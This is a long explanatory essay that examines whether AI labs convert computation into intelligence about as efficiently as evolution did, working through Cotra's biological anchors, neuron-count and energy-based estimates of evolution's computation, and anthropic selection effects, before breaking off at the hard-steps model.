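# Whether AI labs are about as efficient as evolution at turning computation into intelligence

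## The claim and the quantities it compares

Some AI forecasters give weight to the hypothesis that AI labs are about as efficient as natural selection at turning computation into intelligence. If so, a lab would need roughly as much computation to produce human-level intelligence as natural selection did. Natural selection led from animals with a handful of neurons to human beings over more than half a billion years, and the computation it used took place in nervous systems. In a lab, engineers write a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, and computer chips do the computation needed to tune those settings against data.

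The interest in computation is practical, because computation has a price that has fallen at a fairly regular rate for decades. Anyone who knew how much computation intelligence requires could estimate when somebody will be able to afford it, which Scott Alexander calls "simple division" in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Data and algorithms are harder to count because they lack standard units. In 2022, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also gave reasons to think that computation is the scarcest ingredient. Many of the ideas behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers got faster machines. By then, the computation in use had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency (how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance) had improved only 44-fold since 2012 on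 the best-known measure, which covers image recognition. AI systems also improve fairly predictably as their makers use more computation.

### Computation, training and running

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Forecasters measure total computation in FLOP and a machine's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The totals are so large that forecasters think in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, a one followed by 23 zeros. A model that took 10^26 FLOP would have required three orders of magnitude more computation, or 1,000 times as much.

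Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large number of values called parameters. The parameters start out random. In training, the network makes a guess about an example, a program measures the error, and a procedure called gradient descent computes how each parameter affects that error and adjusts all of them at once. Engineers repeat this an enormous number of times. Running the finished network is a separate step that takes much less computation. Alexander illustrates the difference in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). A Japanese supercomputer of the time could perform 10^17 FLOP/s, enough by common estimates to run a network as large as a human brain. Training that network might take 10^30 FLOP at the low end, or about 300,000 years on the same machine.

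Natural selection has no equivalent of the calculation that gradient descent uses to improve a model. Mutations arise at random, an animal lives with its mutations for days or decades, and the feedback is how many offspring it leaves. Most variants fail. The computation evolution uses to find a design is the total across all those lives, including the failures. For a lab, the total covers its successful training runs and everything it tried beforehand.

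### From Moravec's retina to Cotra's anchors

An influential early attempt to predict from biology when AI would arrive left out the computation needed for search. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations scientists understood in most detail, and scaled up to the whole brain, estimating about 10^13 operations per second. He projected the growth of computer speeds and concluded that supercomputers would match the brain, and strong AI would arrive, around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in time, but strong AI did not arrive.

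The inference needs the extra assumption that engineers are "not that incompetent compared to biology" and would need perhaps one or two orders of magnitude more computation than the brain. The wording is not Moravec's but Eliezer Yudkowsky's, who argues on Moravec's behalf in an imaginary debate in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). At the rate computers were improving, even an error of three orders of magnitude would have moved the date by only ten years, so the forecast looked robust. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast in 2001. He used a higher figure for the brain, 2 × 10^16 operations per second, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023.

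In an interview with Daniel Filan, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, said the weakness of these older forecasts was that they allowed too little for the computation needed to find the brain's program. A computer fast enough to run that program is of little use to someone who does not have it. Cotra's 2020 draft report was the first thorough public attempt to estimate how much computation the search would take, though Yudkowsky remembers an anonymous calculation from about 2006 that put the total operations of every brain before modern humans at something like 10^43.

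Cotra's target is transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. In numbers, the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. The forecast has two parts: how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford that much, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets. For the first part Cotra treats the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asks how much computation went into "training" it. That question has no single answer, so Cotra works with six hypotheses, or anchors. Epoch AI summarises them with these medians and weights:

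| Anchor | Training a transformative model takes about as much computation as... | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain performs from birth to age 32, adjusted for worse engineering | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network needs when feedback takes up to about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 65% for the three neural network anchors |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same network needs when feedback takes up to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | |
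| Neural network, long horizon | the same network needs when feedback takes up to about 32 years | 10^37 | |
| Genome | a network needs that has one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | all animal brains have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of them | (all six are much too low) | | 10% |

Epoch AI reports the 65% as 15% for the short horizon, 30% for the medium and 20% for the long, while Astral Codex Ten reports 20%, 30% and 15%.

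The neural network anchors start from an estimate of the brain's computing speed. Cotra takes 10^15 FLOP/s from a study by a colleague, Joe Carlsmith, whose plausible range ran from 10^13 to 10^17, and assumes that a transformative model would have to be ten times larger. In Astral Codex Ten's reconstruction, a model of that size has about 10^15 parameters, and past training runs suggest that training it takes about H × 10^30 FLOP. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds the model must act before anyone can tell whether it acted well. Feedback is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, comes after a ten-minute game for one that plays StarCraft, and takes a lifetime for an animal's genes. H could be anywhere from one second to 10^9 seconds, and that uncertainty alone spreads the estimate over nine orders of magnitude.

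The lifetime anchor is simpler: a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for the roughly 10^9 seconds it takes a person to grow up performs about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median is four orders of magnitude higher, because human devices tend to lag behind nature's and because 10^24 FLOP was already within reach in 2020, yet nothing transformative had happened. The genome anchor lies conceptually between a lifetime and all of evolution, because researchers would have to find something as compact as the genome but could use gradients to search for it.

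The weights are the most subjective part. Cotra told Filan that equal weights gave a similar median date, and that most critics had objected to the weighting. Some thought the lifetime anchor was right, while others doubted that anything less than evolution's computation would be enough. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor less weight because models had always taken longer than people to learn a task, and because of a rough market argument that if a transformative model cost a million dollars, somebody would have built one. Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), described the estimates as "very much in flux". They gave a median date of about 2050, which by 2026 looked about twenty years too late.

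### The argument in steps

Only the evolution anchor rests directly on a comparison with natural selection. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the premise, which is that the network designs and training methods of AI researchers should turn out "about as efficient as natural selection". Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Natural selection produced human intelligence, so at least one process can find a design for it.
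2. That process used some total amount of computation, E. Cotra puts E at about 10^41 FLOP, from roughly 10^16 seconds of evolution and 10^25 FLOP in each second.
3. Computation is what limits both natural selection and AI laboratories, and a FLOP in a nervous system is comparable with a FLOP on a chip.
4. Laboratories turn computation into intelligence about as efficiently as natural selection did.
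5. So a laboratory needs about E FLOP.
6. Trends in prices, budgets and algorithms show roughly when a laboratory will have E FLOP to spend, and transformative AI should arrive around then.

Yudkowsky disputes the third premise. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips plainly use energy differently. Yudkowsky argues that they also use computation differently, and that we are tempted to compare their computation only because we know so little about how either uses it. The analogy shows that two systems' use of the same resource is no reason to expect them to use equal amounts. It is a weaker objection to the narrower idea that computation sets the pace of AI, because the evidence Epoch AI lists for that idea has no parallel for watts. But even if more computation brings better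 AI, that is no reason to think the amount required is close to evolution's.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. One point in its favour is that the obvious considerations point in opposite directions. Engineers have foresight, which natural selection lacks. But evolution had billions of years, whereas camera design, as Cotra remarked to Filan when comparing cameras with eyes, has had about a century of attention from a tiny fraction of humanity. We cannot assume that these two large advantages cancel just because we cannot measure them, and we should be very unsure which is larger. Without further evidence, "about as efficient" is the middle of a wide range and deserves little confidence.

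### Three things that "efficient" can mean

A designer can be efficient at finding a design, meaning that the search takes little computation. For evolution, the search took 10^41 FLOP, according to the evolution anchor.

One kind of efficiency is how little computation a finished design needs to run. The human brain runs on about 10^15 FLOP/s, give or take two orders of magnitude, and its computation was the only quantity that Moravec estimated. Yudkowsky is confident that a sufficiently knowledgeable builder could make a mind that runs on less. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to perform an enormous number of operations in parallel, whereas a chip can carry out billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one operation for operation, but the reverse is not true in general. This is a good reason to think a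 mind could run on less computation than the brain, but it doesn't show how close present designs are to doing so.

A design can also be efficient at learning within one lifetime. A person's brain uses about 10^24 FLOP while growing up, but learning takes experience as well as computation. Data efficiency means how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level. A learner can need little computation but a lot of experience. For example, a machine might process a million examples with less computation than a brain uses on a few hundred.

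A laboratory can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose that a laboratory uses 10^30 FLOP for all its research and produces a model as capable as a person. The model needs 10^17 FLOP/s to run, and it needs a thousand times as much practice as a human apprentice to master a new trade. On Cotra's figures, the laboratory's search used eleven orders of magnitude less computation than natural selection, but its model takes two orders of magnitude more computation to run than the brain. Someone who looked only at data efficiency would call the laboratory hopelessly inefficient, while someone who looked only at the search would expect transformative AI very early.

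A training run is hard to place in this scheme. The post *Natural selection vs gradient descent* argues that gradient descent resembles learning within a life. Natural selection shaped the brain's layout, starting state and learning rules, whereas people choose these for a neural network, with gradient descent as the learning rule. But a newborn is not a blank slate, as Astral Codex Ten points out. Part of what a person knows comes from the experience of ancestors, while a network with random parameters has to learn everything from its training data. A training run therefore corresponds partly to childhood learning and partly to evolution, and comparing it with only one of them is misleading.

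### A central estimate or an upper bound

The evolution anchor can be used in two ways, which need different evidence. If labs are about as efficient as natural selection, 10^41 FLOP is a central estimate of what they need, and the true figure might be 10^38 or 10^44. If they are at least as efficient, 10^41 is a soft upper bound, meaning it would probably be enough and labs may need much less.

Cotra's table uses the anchor in the central sense. Evolution's total is the median of one hypothesis, which gets a tenth of the weight, and another tenth goes to the possibility that even this much computation is far too little. Many readers have instead treated the anchor as a bound. Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, calls the evolution analysis "very conservative" in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary on his blog Cold Takes. His reason is that machine learning can make much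 faster progress than the trial and error of natural selection. He concludes that even extreme milestones, including this one, will probably become affordable this century if AI models keep growing and improving at the rates Cotra estimates. Ahuja and Schmidt also treat it as the most conservative of the anchors in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*.

The upper bound is easier to defend than the estimate because it still holds if labs turn out to be more efficient than evolution. Only a discovery that they are less efficient would count against it. The bound also holds if the total includes computation that was not needed. Astral Codex Ten asks, for example, whether Australia's marsupials were strictly necessary for human intelligence. If they were not, 10^41 is too high as an estimate of what the search required but still valid as an upper bound. The bound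 supports a weaker conclusion, however, because it gives a date by which the computation should be sufficient but does not show how much sooner a smaller amount might be enough.

Treating 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound still assumes that someone with that much computation would know how to use it. Sempere, who finds the bound persuasive in principle, objects that rerunning evolution would require simulating the animals' environment as well as their neurons, just as a program that learns Go must keep track of the board. Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) raises the harder problem that we do not know how to specify the space of designs to search, so a laboratory could search the wrong space and find nothing even if it used as much computation as evolution did.

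### What to count on each side

An estimator who wants a ratio between evolution's spending and a laboratory's has to settle several questions before doing any arithmetic.

| Side | Choice | Smaller count | Larger count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Whose brains | Our direct ancestors | Every animal with neurons |
| Evolution | What besides brains | Nothing | The environment that the animals lived in |
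| Laboratories | Which computation | The final training run | Every experiment and failed run |
| Laboratories | Whose work | One laboratory | The whole field on whose methods it builds |
| Laboratories | Which year's methods | The most recent | Those of 2020, as in Cotra's anchors |

These adjustments are large. Cotra's total assumes about 10^21 animals alive at any one time, so counting only a single line of descent, one animal after another, would lower it by about 21 orders of magnitude. It would also leave out all the rivals whose failure made selection possible. In the other direction, Ahuja and Schmidt list one critic's figure of 10^60 FLOP for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules.

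Most importantly, the comparison should count the same things on both sides. If evolution's total covers all animals, including the lines that died out, the labs' total should cover all experiments, including the ones researchers abandoned. Evolution's 10^41 FLOP is nearly 17 orders of magnitude more than the roughly 2.5 × 10^24 used to train Google's 2022 model PaLM, but only evolution's figure includes failures. PaLM also lacked human-level intelligence. Efficiency is output for a given input, so a lab that has used less computation than evolution has shown greater efficiency only to the extent that its system can match the abilities of what evolution produced.

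## Estimating how much computation evolution used

Cotra's total is the product of three numbers:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra counts the seconds from the first neurons to the present. Almost every animal has neurons, so Cotra assumes that nervous systems appeared around when animals split from other complex life, some 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounds down.

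The number of animals is the number alive at a typical moment. In the passage Sempere quotes, Cotra starts from nematodes, a phylum of tiny worms with an estimated 10^20 to 10^22 alive today. Cotra assumes that animals with tiny nervous systems have always been about this numerous and that our average ancestor was such an animal.

The last number is the computing speed needed to simulate one worm's nervous system in real time. Cotra assumes 10^4 FLOP/s without deriving it, but this is consistent with the figure for people. A human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other, so a brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs between one and ten FLOP per synapse per second. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons joined by roughly 7,000 synapses. At the same rate, it would need between 7,000 and 70,000 FLOP/s.

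### Varying the factors

| Factor | Cotra's value | Low value | High value | Resulting total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10^16 s | 3 × 10^14 s (10 million years) | 3 × 10^16 s (a billion years) | 3 × 10^39 to 3 × 10^41 |
| Animals alive at once | 10^21 | 10^20 | 10^22 | 10^40 to 10^42 |
| FLOP/s per animal | 10^4 | 3 × 10^2 | 3 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^39 to 3 × 10^49 |

Even drastically shortening the time lowers the total by only one and a half orders of magnitude. The low value counts only the time since roughly when the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split from those of gorillas, on the view that everything essential to general intelligence has appeared since then.

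As long as the animals are worms, the computation per animal affects the total most. The table's range for it comes from different ways of simulating a neuron. A model that lumps many neurons together may need only 1 FLOP/s per neuron, whereas one that divides each neuron into many electrical compartments may need 10^10. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that estimates for the human brain vary almost as widely, from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. In a study of the brain published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Carlsmith warns that it is easier to show that some amount of computation is enough to do what a brain does than to show that the task needs that much. Such estimates will therefore tend to be too high, which matters less for an upper bound than for a central estimate.

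### Why worms dominate the total, and whether they should

At 10^15 FLOP/s each, seven billion human brains perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the nematodes. But before agriculture there were fewer than ten million people, and their brains together performed about 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' total. On these figures, one human brain performs as much computation as 10^11 nematodes, but nematodes outnumbered those early people by 10^14 to one.

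There is a good reason to leave most of them out. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and nematodes descend from it too. Since then, no nematode has passed a gene for a better brain to any ancestor of ours. Cotra's worms are meant to represent our ancestors, but our own line was worm-sized for only a small part of the period, since fish-like vertebrates appear in the fossil record more than 500 million years ago. If the line had always consisted of ten million animals with brains as fast as ours, the total would be 10^38 FLOP, three orders of magnitude below Cotra's. This assumes brains that are much too fast for most of the period, but probably too few animals for the time when our ancestors were small.

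The figure of 10^41 FLOP is reasonable as an upper bound, but it is probably too high as a central estimate of what the search for human intelligence took. Most of it comes from animals like worms whose descendants are still worms half a billion years later. The argument for counting them is that a search includes its failures, and nothing marked out our branch in advance as the one that would lead to human intelligence. But these worms seem more like successful organisms that kept reproducing than like failed experiments. By Ahuja and Schmidt's figures, the world's nematodes perform as much computation every two seconds as it took to train GPT-4, and nobody thinks that two seconds of worm life produce anything comparable.

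### An earlier count of neurons

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) asked what it would take to repeat the evolution of intelligence on a computer. They counted neurons because testing the candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of artificial evolution, and testing a candidate for intelligence may require simulating its brain as it develops, learns and thinks. They left out the world's roughly 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar microbes because they thought the insights useful for AI lie in nervous systems. For example, engineers don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell, because computers run on electricity.

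They assume there are 10^19 insects, each with the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24 neurons. This is a generous estimate, because most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. They then multiply by ten to include crustaceans, birds, mammals and the rest, which gives 10^25. The nematodes in Cotra's estimate have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, so the two counts differ by a factor of only about 30.

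The computation needed to simulate each neuron matters far more. To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer must run 10^9 times faster than life, so it needs 10^34 FLOP/s for every FLOP/s used to simulate each neuron. With neuron models that use between 1 and 10^10 FLOP/s, the computer needs between 10^34 and 10^44 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44, but the low end does not follow from their inputs. This error affects their conclusion that even a century of hardware progress would not close the gap. The fastest computer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. A century at that pace leads to about 10^31 FLOP/s, which would just reach their low end but is a factor of 1,000 below the corrected one.

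These figures are speeds, in FLOP per second. The replay lasts a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the corrected range corresponds to a total of 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's estimate is just below this range. A very simple neuron model, at 1,000 FLOP/s, gives a total of 3 × 10^44 FLOP.

### Estimates from energy

Another approach is to estimate evolution's computation from the energy available to life on Earth, since computation uses energy. We know that energy much better than we know how many worms lived in the Cambrian.

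Landauer's principle links the two. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states become one, so the entropy of its memory falls. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so the computer must release heat. The minimum is kT ln 2 joules per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, about the temperature of the Earth's surface, this is 3 × 10^-21 joules. A FLOP on 32-bit numbers would need at least about 10^-19 joules, according to *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025), whereas current chips use about 10^-11. The limit does not apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasing information.

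The forecaster Ege Erdil used the principle to put a ceiling on evolution's computation in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. Ahuja and Schmidt give the steps. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space, that would pay for about 10^47 bit erasures a year. Erdil then makes four reductions:

- two orders of magnitude because the Earth is at about 300 K;
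- two or three because a FLOP probably takes between 100 and 1,000 erasures;
- four or five because real physical systems do not reach Landauer's limit;
- two or three because most of the energy does nothing for evolution.

Together these reductions come to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, which leaves 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year, or 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP over a billion years. Erdil uses 10^36 FLOP a year, which gives a total of 10^45. Erdil chose a number high enough to be a safe upper bound, and argues in the comments on the post that a loose bound is much easier to justify than a tight one for a physical process that nobody understands well.

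Two of the reductions can be checked. *AI Timelines on the Precipice* counts the logic gates needed to add two 32-bit numbers and arrives at 409 operations per FLOP, in the middle of Erdil's range of 100 to 1,000. A real brain that uses 20 watts to perform 10^15 FLOP/s uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, about four or five orders of magnitude above the limit for 100 to 1,000 erasures. Whether any brain could do much better is disputed. Yudkowsky put the gap at about six orders of magnitude, Jacob Cannell replied that wiring and analogue synapses make the practical limit far higher, and *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* answers Cannell. The dispute doesn't affect the estimate, which needs only the energy that brains actually use.

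Ahuja and Schmidt take that shortcut. They replace Landauer's limit with the energy a person actually spends per FLOP. One version divides the energy in a person's whole diet by the brain's computation, and the other uses only the brain's own energy. Their results, rounded, are:

| Energy cost of a FLOP taken from | Upper bound (FLOP) | Lower bound (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit | 6 × 10^46 | 6 × 10^35 | 6 × 10^41 |
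| The human body | 2 × 10^40 | 2 × 10^35 | 2 × 10^37 |
| The human brain | 6 × 10^40 | 2 × 10^36 | 9 × 10^37 |

The upper bound based on the body is lower than the one based on the brain because the body also uses energy for muscles, digestion and warmth. Both bounds are slightly below Cotra's 10^41, and Ahuja and Schmidt recommend the lower one to anyone who accepts the rest of Cotra's framework.

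That agreement is less impressive given which energy each estimate counts. Erdil starts from the energy that the Earth radiates, which in the long run equals the sunlight it absorbs. Ahuja and Schmidt's spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, starts from the energy that the Sun sends towards the Earth. The two differ only by the roughly 30% that is reflected, which is trivial here. The share of sunlight that ends up in nervous systems matters much more. Ahuja and Schmidt write that they treat all the energy absorbed in a billion years as if a human body or brain had converted it. At 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, that would be about 2 × 10^47 FLOP, or about three million times their bound for the brain. Their model must therefore contain a further reduction of about that size, which they do not explain in the text.

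But a reduction of that size is plausible. Plants turn roughly a thousandth of the sunlight into food, animals burn a modest part of that food, and most animals spend only a few per cent of their energy on nervous tissue. If nervous systems receive about a millionth of the sunlight, the total is 2 × 10^41 FLOP, close to Cotra's estimate. Erdil assumes they receive a hundredth to a thousandth, and this difference explains most of the gap between 10^41 and 10^45.

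The energy route gives Cotra's figure some support, but it is not fully independent. Any conversion that uses the human brain relies on the same estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, which is uncertain by two orders of magnitude in each direction. It also assumes that an average joule of sunlight supports less computation than a joule used by a person. This assumption is safe if only neurons count, but it may be false if the copying and reading of genes inside every cell also counts as computation. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, estimates that the biosphere as a whole computes orders of magnitude more efficiently than today's supercomputers.

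### The cost of a world

None of these estimates includes the simulated environment that Sempere thinks a rerun would need. *A review of the Bio Anchors report* adds that the brains would need simulated bodies to sense and act with. Given the state of virtual reality, Lin does not think the environment is a technological obstacle, but thinks it could take a significant share of the computation.

Sempere thinks the missing computation could be anywhere from nearly negligible, for something like the video game Minecraft, to overwhelming, for a whole planet. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated totals for two modest cases. Hardware that can run Minecraft performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a computer that simulated the Earth's atmosphere could perform 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Running them for the whole of evolution would add 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, respectively. Both amounts are less than a hundred-billionth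 of 10^41 FLOP, so they can be ignored.

These cases don't settle the matter, because a single game of Minecraft cannot provide separate experiences for 10^21 animals. A fairer test divides the Earth's surface into squares ten metres across and gives each one a graphics card running at 10^12 FLOP/s. That requires 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s, half of what Cotra allows for the neurons, so it raises the total by only half. But if each worm needs 10^11 FLOP/s for its own simulated environment, the total rises to 10^48 FLOP. The estimate therefore depends on how finely the simulated world must respond to the smallest animals.

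The most extreme approach is to simulate every molecule. A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose argues for it in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, because neurons have no special status in natural selection. When a child learns, brain activity directly improves the brain. Evolution changes DNA instead, and what an animal learns in its lifetime does not alter the genes it passes on. A neuron's activity matters only through its effect on survival and reproduction, and the same is true of a heartbeat or the weather. The blogger assumes 10^28 atoms for each of 10^10 people, multiplies by 10^6 to cover everything else, and assumes one FLOP per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. The post gives a total of 10^70 FLOP, but the factors multiply to 10^60, as Ahuja and Schmidt noticed. Even 10^60 is far too low for a real molecular simulation, which normally needs about 10^15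 steps for each simulated second.

The premise about DNA is right, but it does not follow that a rerun of evolution must include every molecule. A computer has to run a candidate's brain to find out how intelligently it behaves, but it does not have to simulate the heart. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would resemble nature at all. A designed environment could reward abstract reasoning directly, and a well-chosen test might take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life. Cotra's report similarly argues that a model that learns from text or images needs almost no computation for its surroundings, and that simulating the surroundings of a program that plays video games takes about as much computation as running the game.

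A coarse world would probably be enough to train something intelligent, so simulating the environment is unlikely to add many orders of magnitude to the computation a lab needs. But evolution is evidence only that its own process works in a world as rich as the Earth. The more a designer simplifies that world, the more the case depends on the designer's judgement about which details mattered. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that could produce human-level intelligence, and gave up. They could not decide how fine the detail should be, how much of the planet to include or which stretches of history to skip. They also saw that any answer would replace an estimate of the computation evolution used with a guess about how much it could have used.

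### Mixing up the figures

It is easy to confuse the computation evolution used with the computation a rerun would need, partly because Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP mixes the two. Neurons do not perform floating-point operations. A brain's FLOP/s is the speed of a computer that could stand in for it, so Cotra's total covers only the computation needed to imitate all the neurons. A full rerun could take more, either because it would also have to simulate the environment or because Earth was lucky and most such planets never produce intelligence. It could also take much less, since Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could avoid many of natural selection's inefficiencies. An energy budget cannot determine how much computation a rerun needs, because a computer may use far more energy simulating a process than the process itself used. Ahuja and Schmidt make this point, yet their table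 of criticisms lists Erdil's 10^45 as the computation needed to simulate the whole Earth, when it is an upper bound on the computation that actually took place.

People quote both 10^43 and 10^45 as "the evolution anchor", but Cotra's median is 10^41. The number 10^43 matches the anonymous calculation from about 2006 that Yudkowsky remembers, and 10^45 is Erdil's deliberately loose bound. Mistaking 10^45 for Cotra's median makes evolution seem to have used 10,000 times more computation, and makes a lab that matches its results seem 10,000 times more efficient relative to evolution.

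## Correcting the estimate for luck

Suppose evolution produces intelligence on only one in a million life-bearing planets, and uses 10^41 FLOP on each planet whether it succeeds or not. The inhabitants of the lucky planet know only their own evolutionary history, so they may conclude that 10^41 FLOP is enough. But anyone who tried to produce intelligence by running evolution would need about a million attempts, or 10^47 FLOP. The inhabitants can't discover this from their own existence, because nobody lives on the other planets to report a failure. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because observers can only find themselves where observers evolved.

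Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and such brains evolve on most planets with life. Under Hard Intelligence there is no such path, and they evolve on only one planet in 10^1000. Every civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors, whichever hypothesis is true. If Hard Intelligence is true, 10^41 FLOP is useless as an upper bound on what a rerun of evolution would need.

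### Two ways to reason from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about what we can learn from the fact that we exist. The self-sampling assumption is that an observer should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class, which might be "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings". The self-indication assumption adds that, other things equal, an observer's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

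Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You wake up in one of the rooms. With self-sampling alone, you start out thinking heads and tails are equally likely. If you then learn that your room is one of the first ten, you should be about 99% confident of heads, because everyone would be in one of those rooms after heads but only 1% of people would be after tails. If you add self-indication, you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, and learning that your room is one of the first ten brings you back to even odds.

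Under self-sampling, the fact that we evolved doesn't change how likely the two hypotheses are, because all evolved intelligent beings live on planets where evolution succeeded. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, had already warned biologists that they could misread the evolutionary record by ignoring this selection effect. If we start out thinking the two hypotheses are equally likely, self-indication instead makes Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence, which would overwhelm any contrary evidence we could realistically collect. Self-indication would also make anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance of infinitely many observers like us certain that they exist. Many people see such results as a reason to reject self-indication.

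Even the self-indication assumption doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. We live on a planet 4.5 billion years old and see no sign of aliens, and few observers would be in that position if intelligence arose quickly everywhere. The assumption is therefore compatible with evolution taking billions of years to produce intelligence and sometimes failing.

The astrophysicist Daniel Whitmire has raised a newer objection to Carter's reasoning about the origin of life. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) explains that Carter gives life on Earth a probability of 1 whether or not life starts easily, since we could not have observed a lifeless Earth, so Bayes' theorem leaves the odds of an easy origin unchanged. Whitmire replies that we should use the probabilities as they stood before life arose, as we do when we test a theory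 against facts we already knew. Life on Earth is then evidence that life starts easily, and the same reasoning would apply to intelligence. The dispute is unresolved, so it is safer to look for evidence that counts even under self-sampling.

### Intelligence in other lineages

The selection effect guarantees that every step needed for our existence happened at least once, but it does not guarantee that any step happened again in another lineage. Convergent evolution, in which lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore evidence that the ability is not extremely hard to evolve.

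Evolution evidently got from very simple nervous systems to complex learning several times, which makes it unlikely that this step needed a one-in-a-million accident. Octopuses remember, communicate visually and use tools, although our last common ancestor with them was a tiny wormlike animal. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can pass mirror tests of self-recognition.

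This evidence does not cover traits that all these animals inherited from a common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once, although some zoologists now argue that comb jellies evolved theirs separately. If the neuron was a lucky invention, octopuses and crows benefited from the same luck as we did. The common ancestor may also have had less obvious advantages. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that the ancestor already had. The lineages also share a planet, and the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs may have given both birds and elephants their opportunity.

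There is also no evidence from convergent evolution for the last stretch, from an elephant's or a crow's abilities to ours, because no other living species has made that transition. An octopus's brain may work in a way that does not scale up, just as a chess program can beat any human but can't easily be adapted to other tasks. Still, the lack of another living species with human-like intelligence is only weak evidence that the transition was hard. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such intelligence may have evolved more than once among our relatives before our species took over the niche.

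### The hard-steps model

Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of ten billion years. Evolution and the aging of stars seem to be unrelated, so we would not expect them to take similar amounts of time. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) illustrates how rarely unrelated timescales coincide: of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives, only 1.3% are within a factor of ten of one year. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to find ourselves on a young planet. If it usually takes much longer, it will evolve on only a few planets before their stars make them uninhabitable, and often late in that period. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence is improbable on any given planet.

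The hard-steps model makes this argument precise. A hard step is a necessary change that would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. The steps happen in order, each with a small and constant chance per year, so the probability of completing n of them within time t is proportional to t^n. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the main prediction. On the rare planets where all n steps happen within the habitable lifetime t_h, the average time of step m is:

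t_m = m × t_h / (n + 1)

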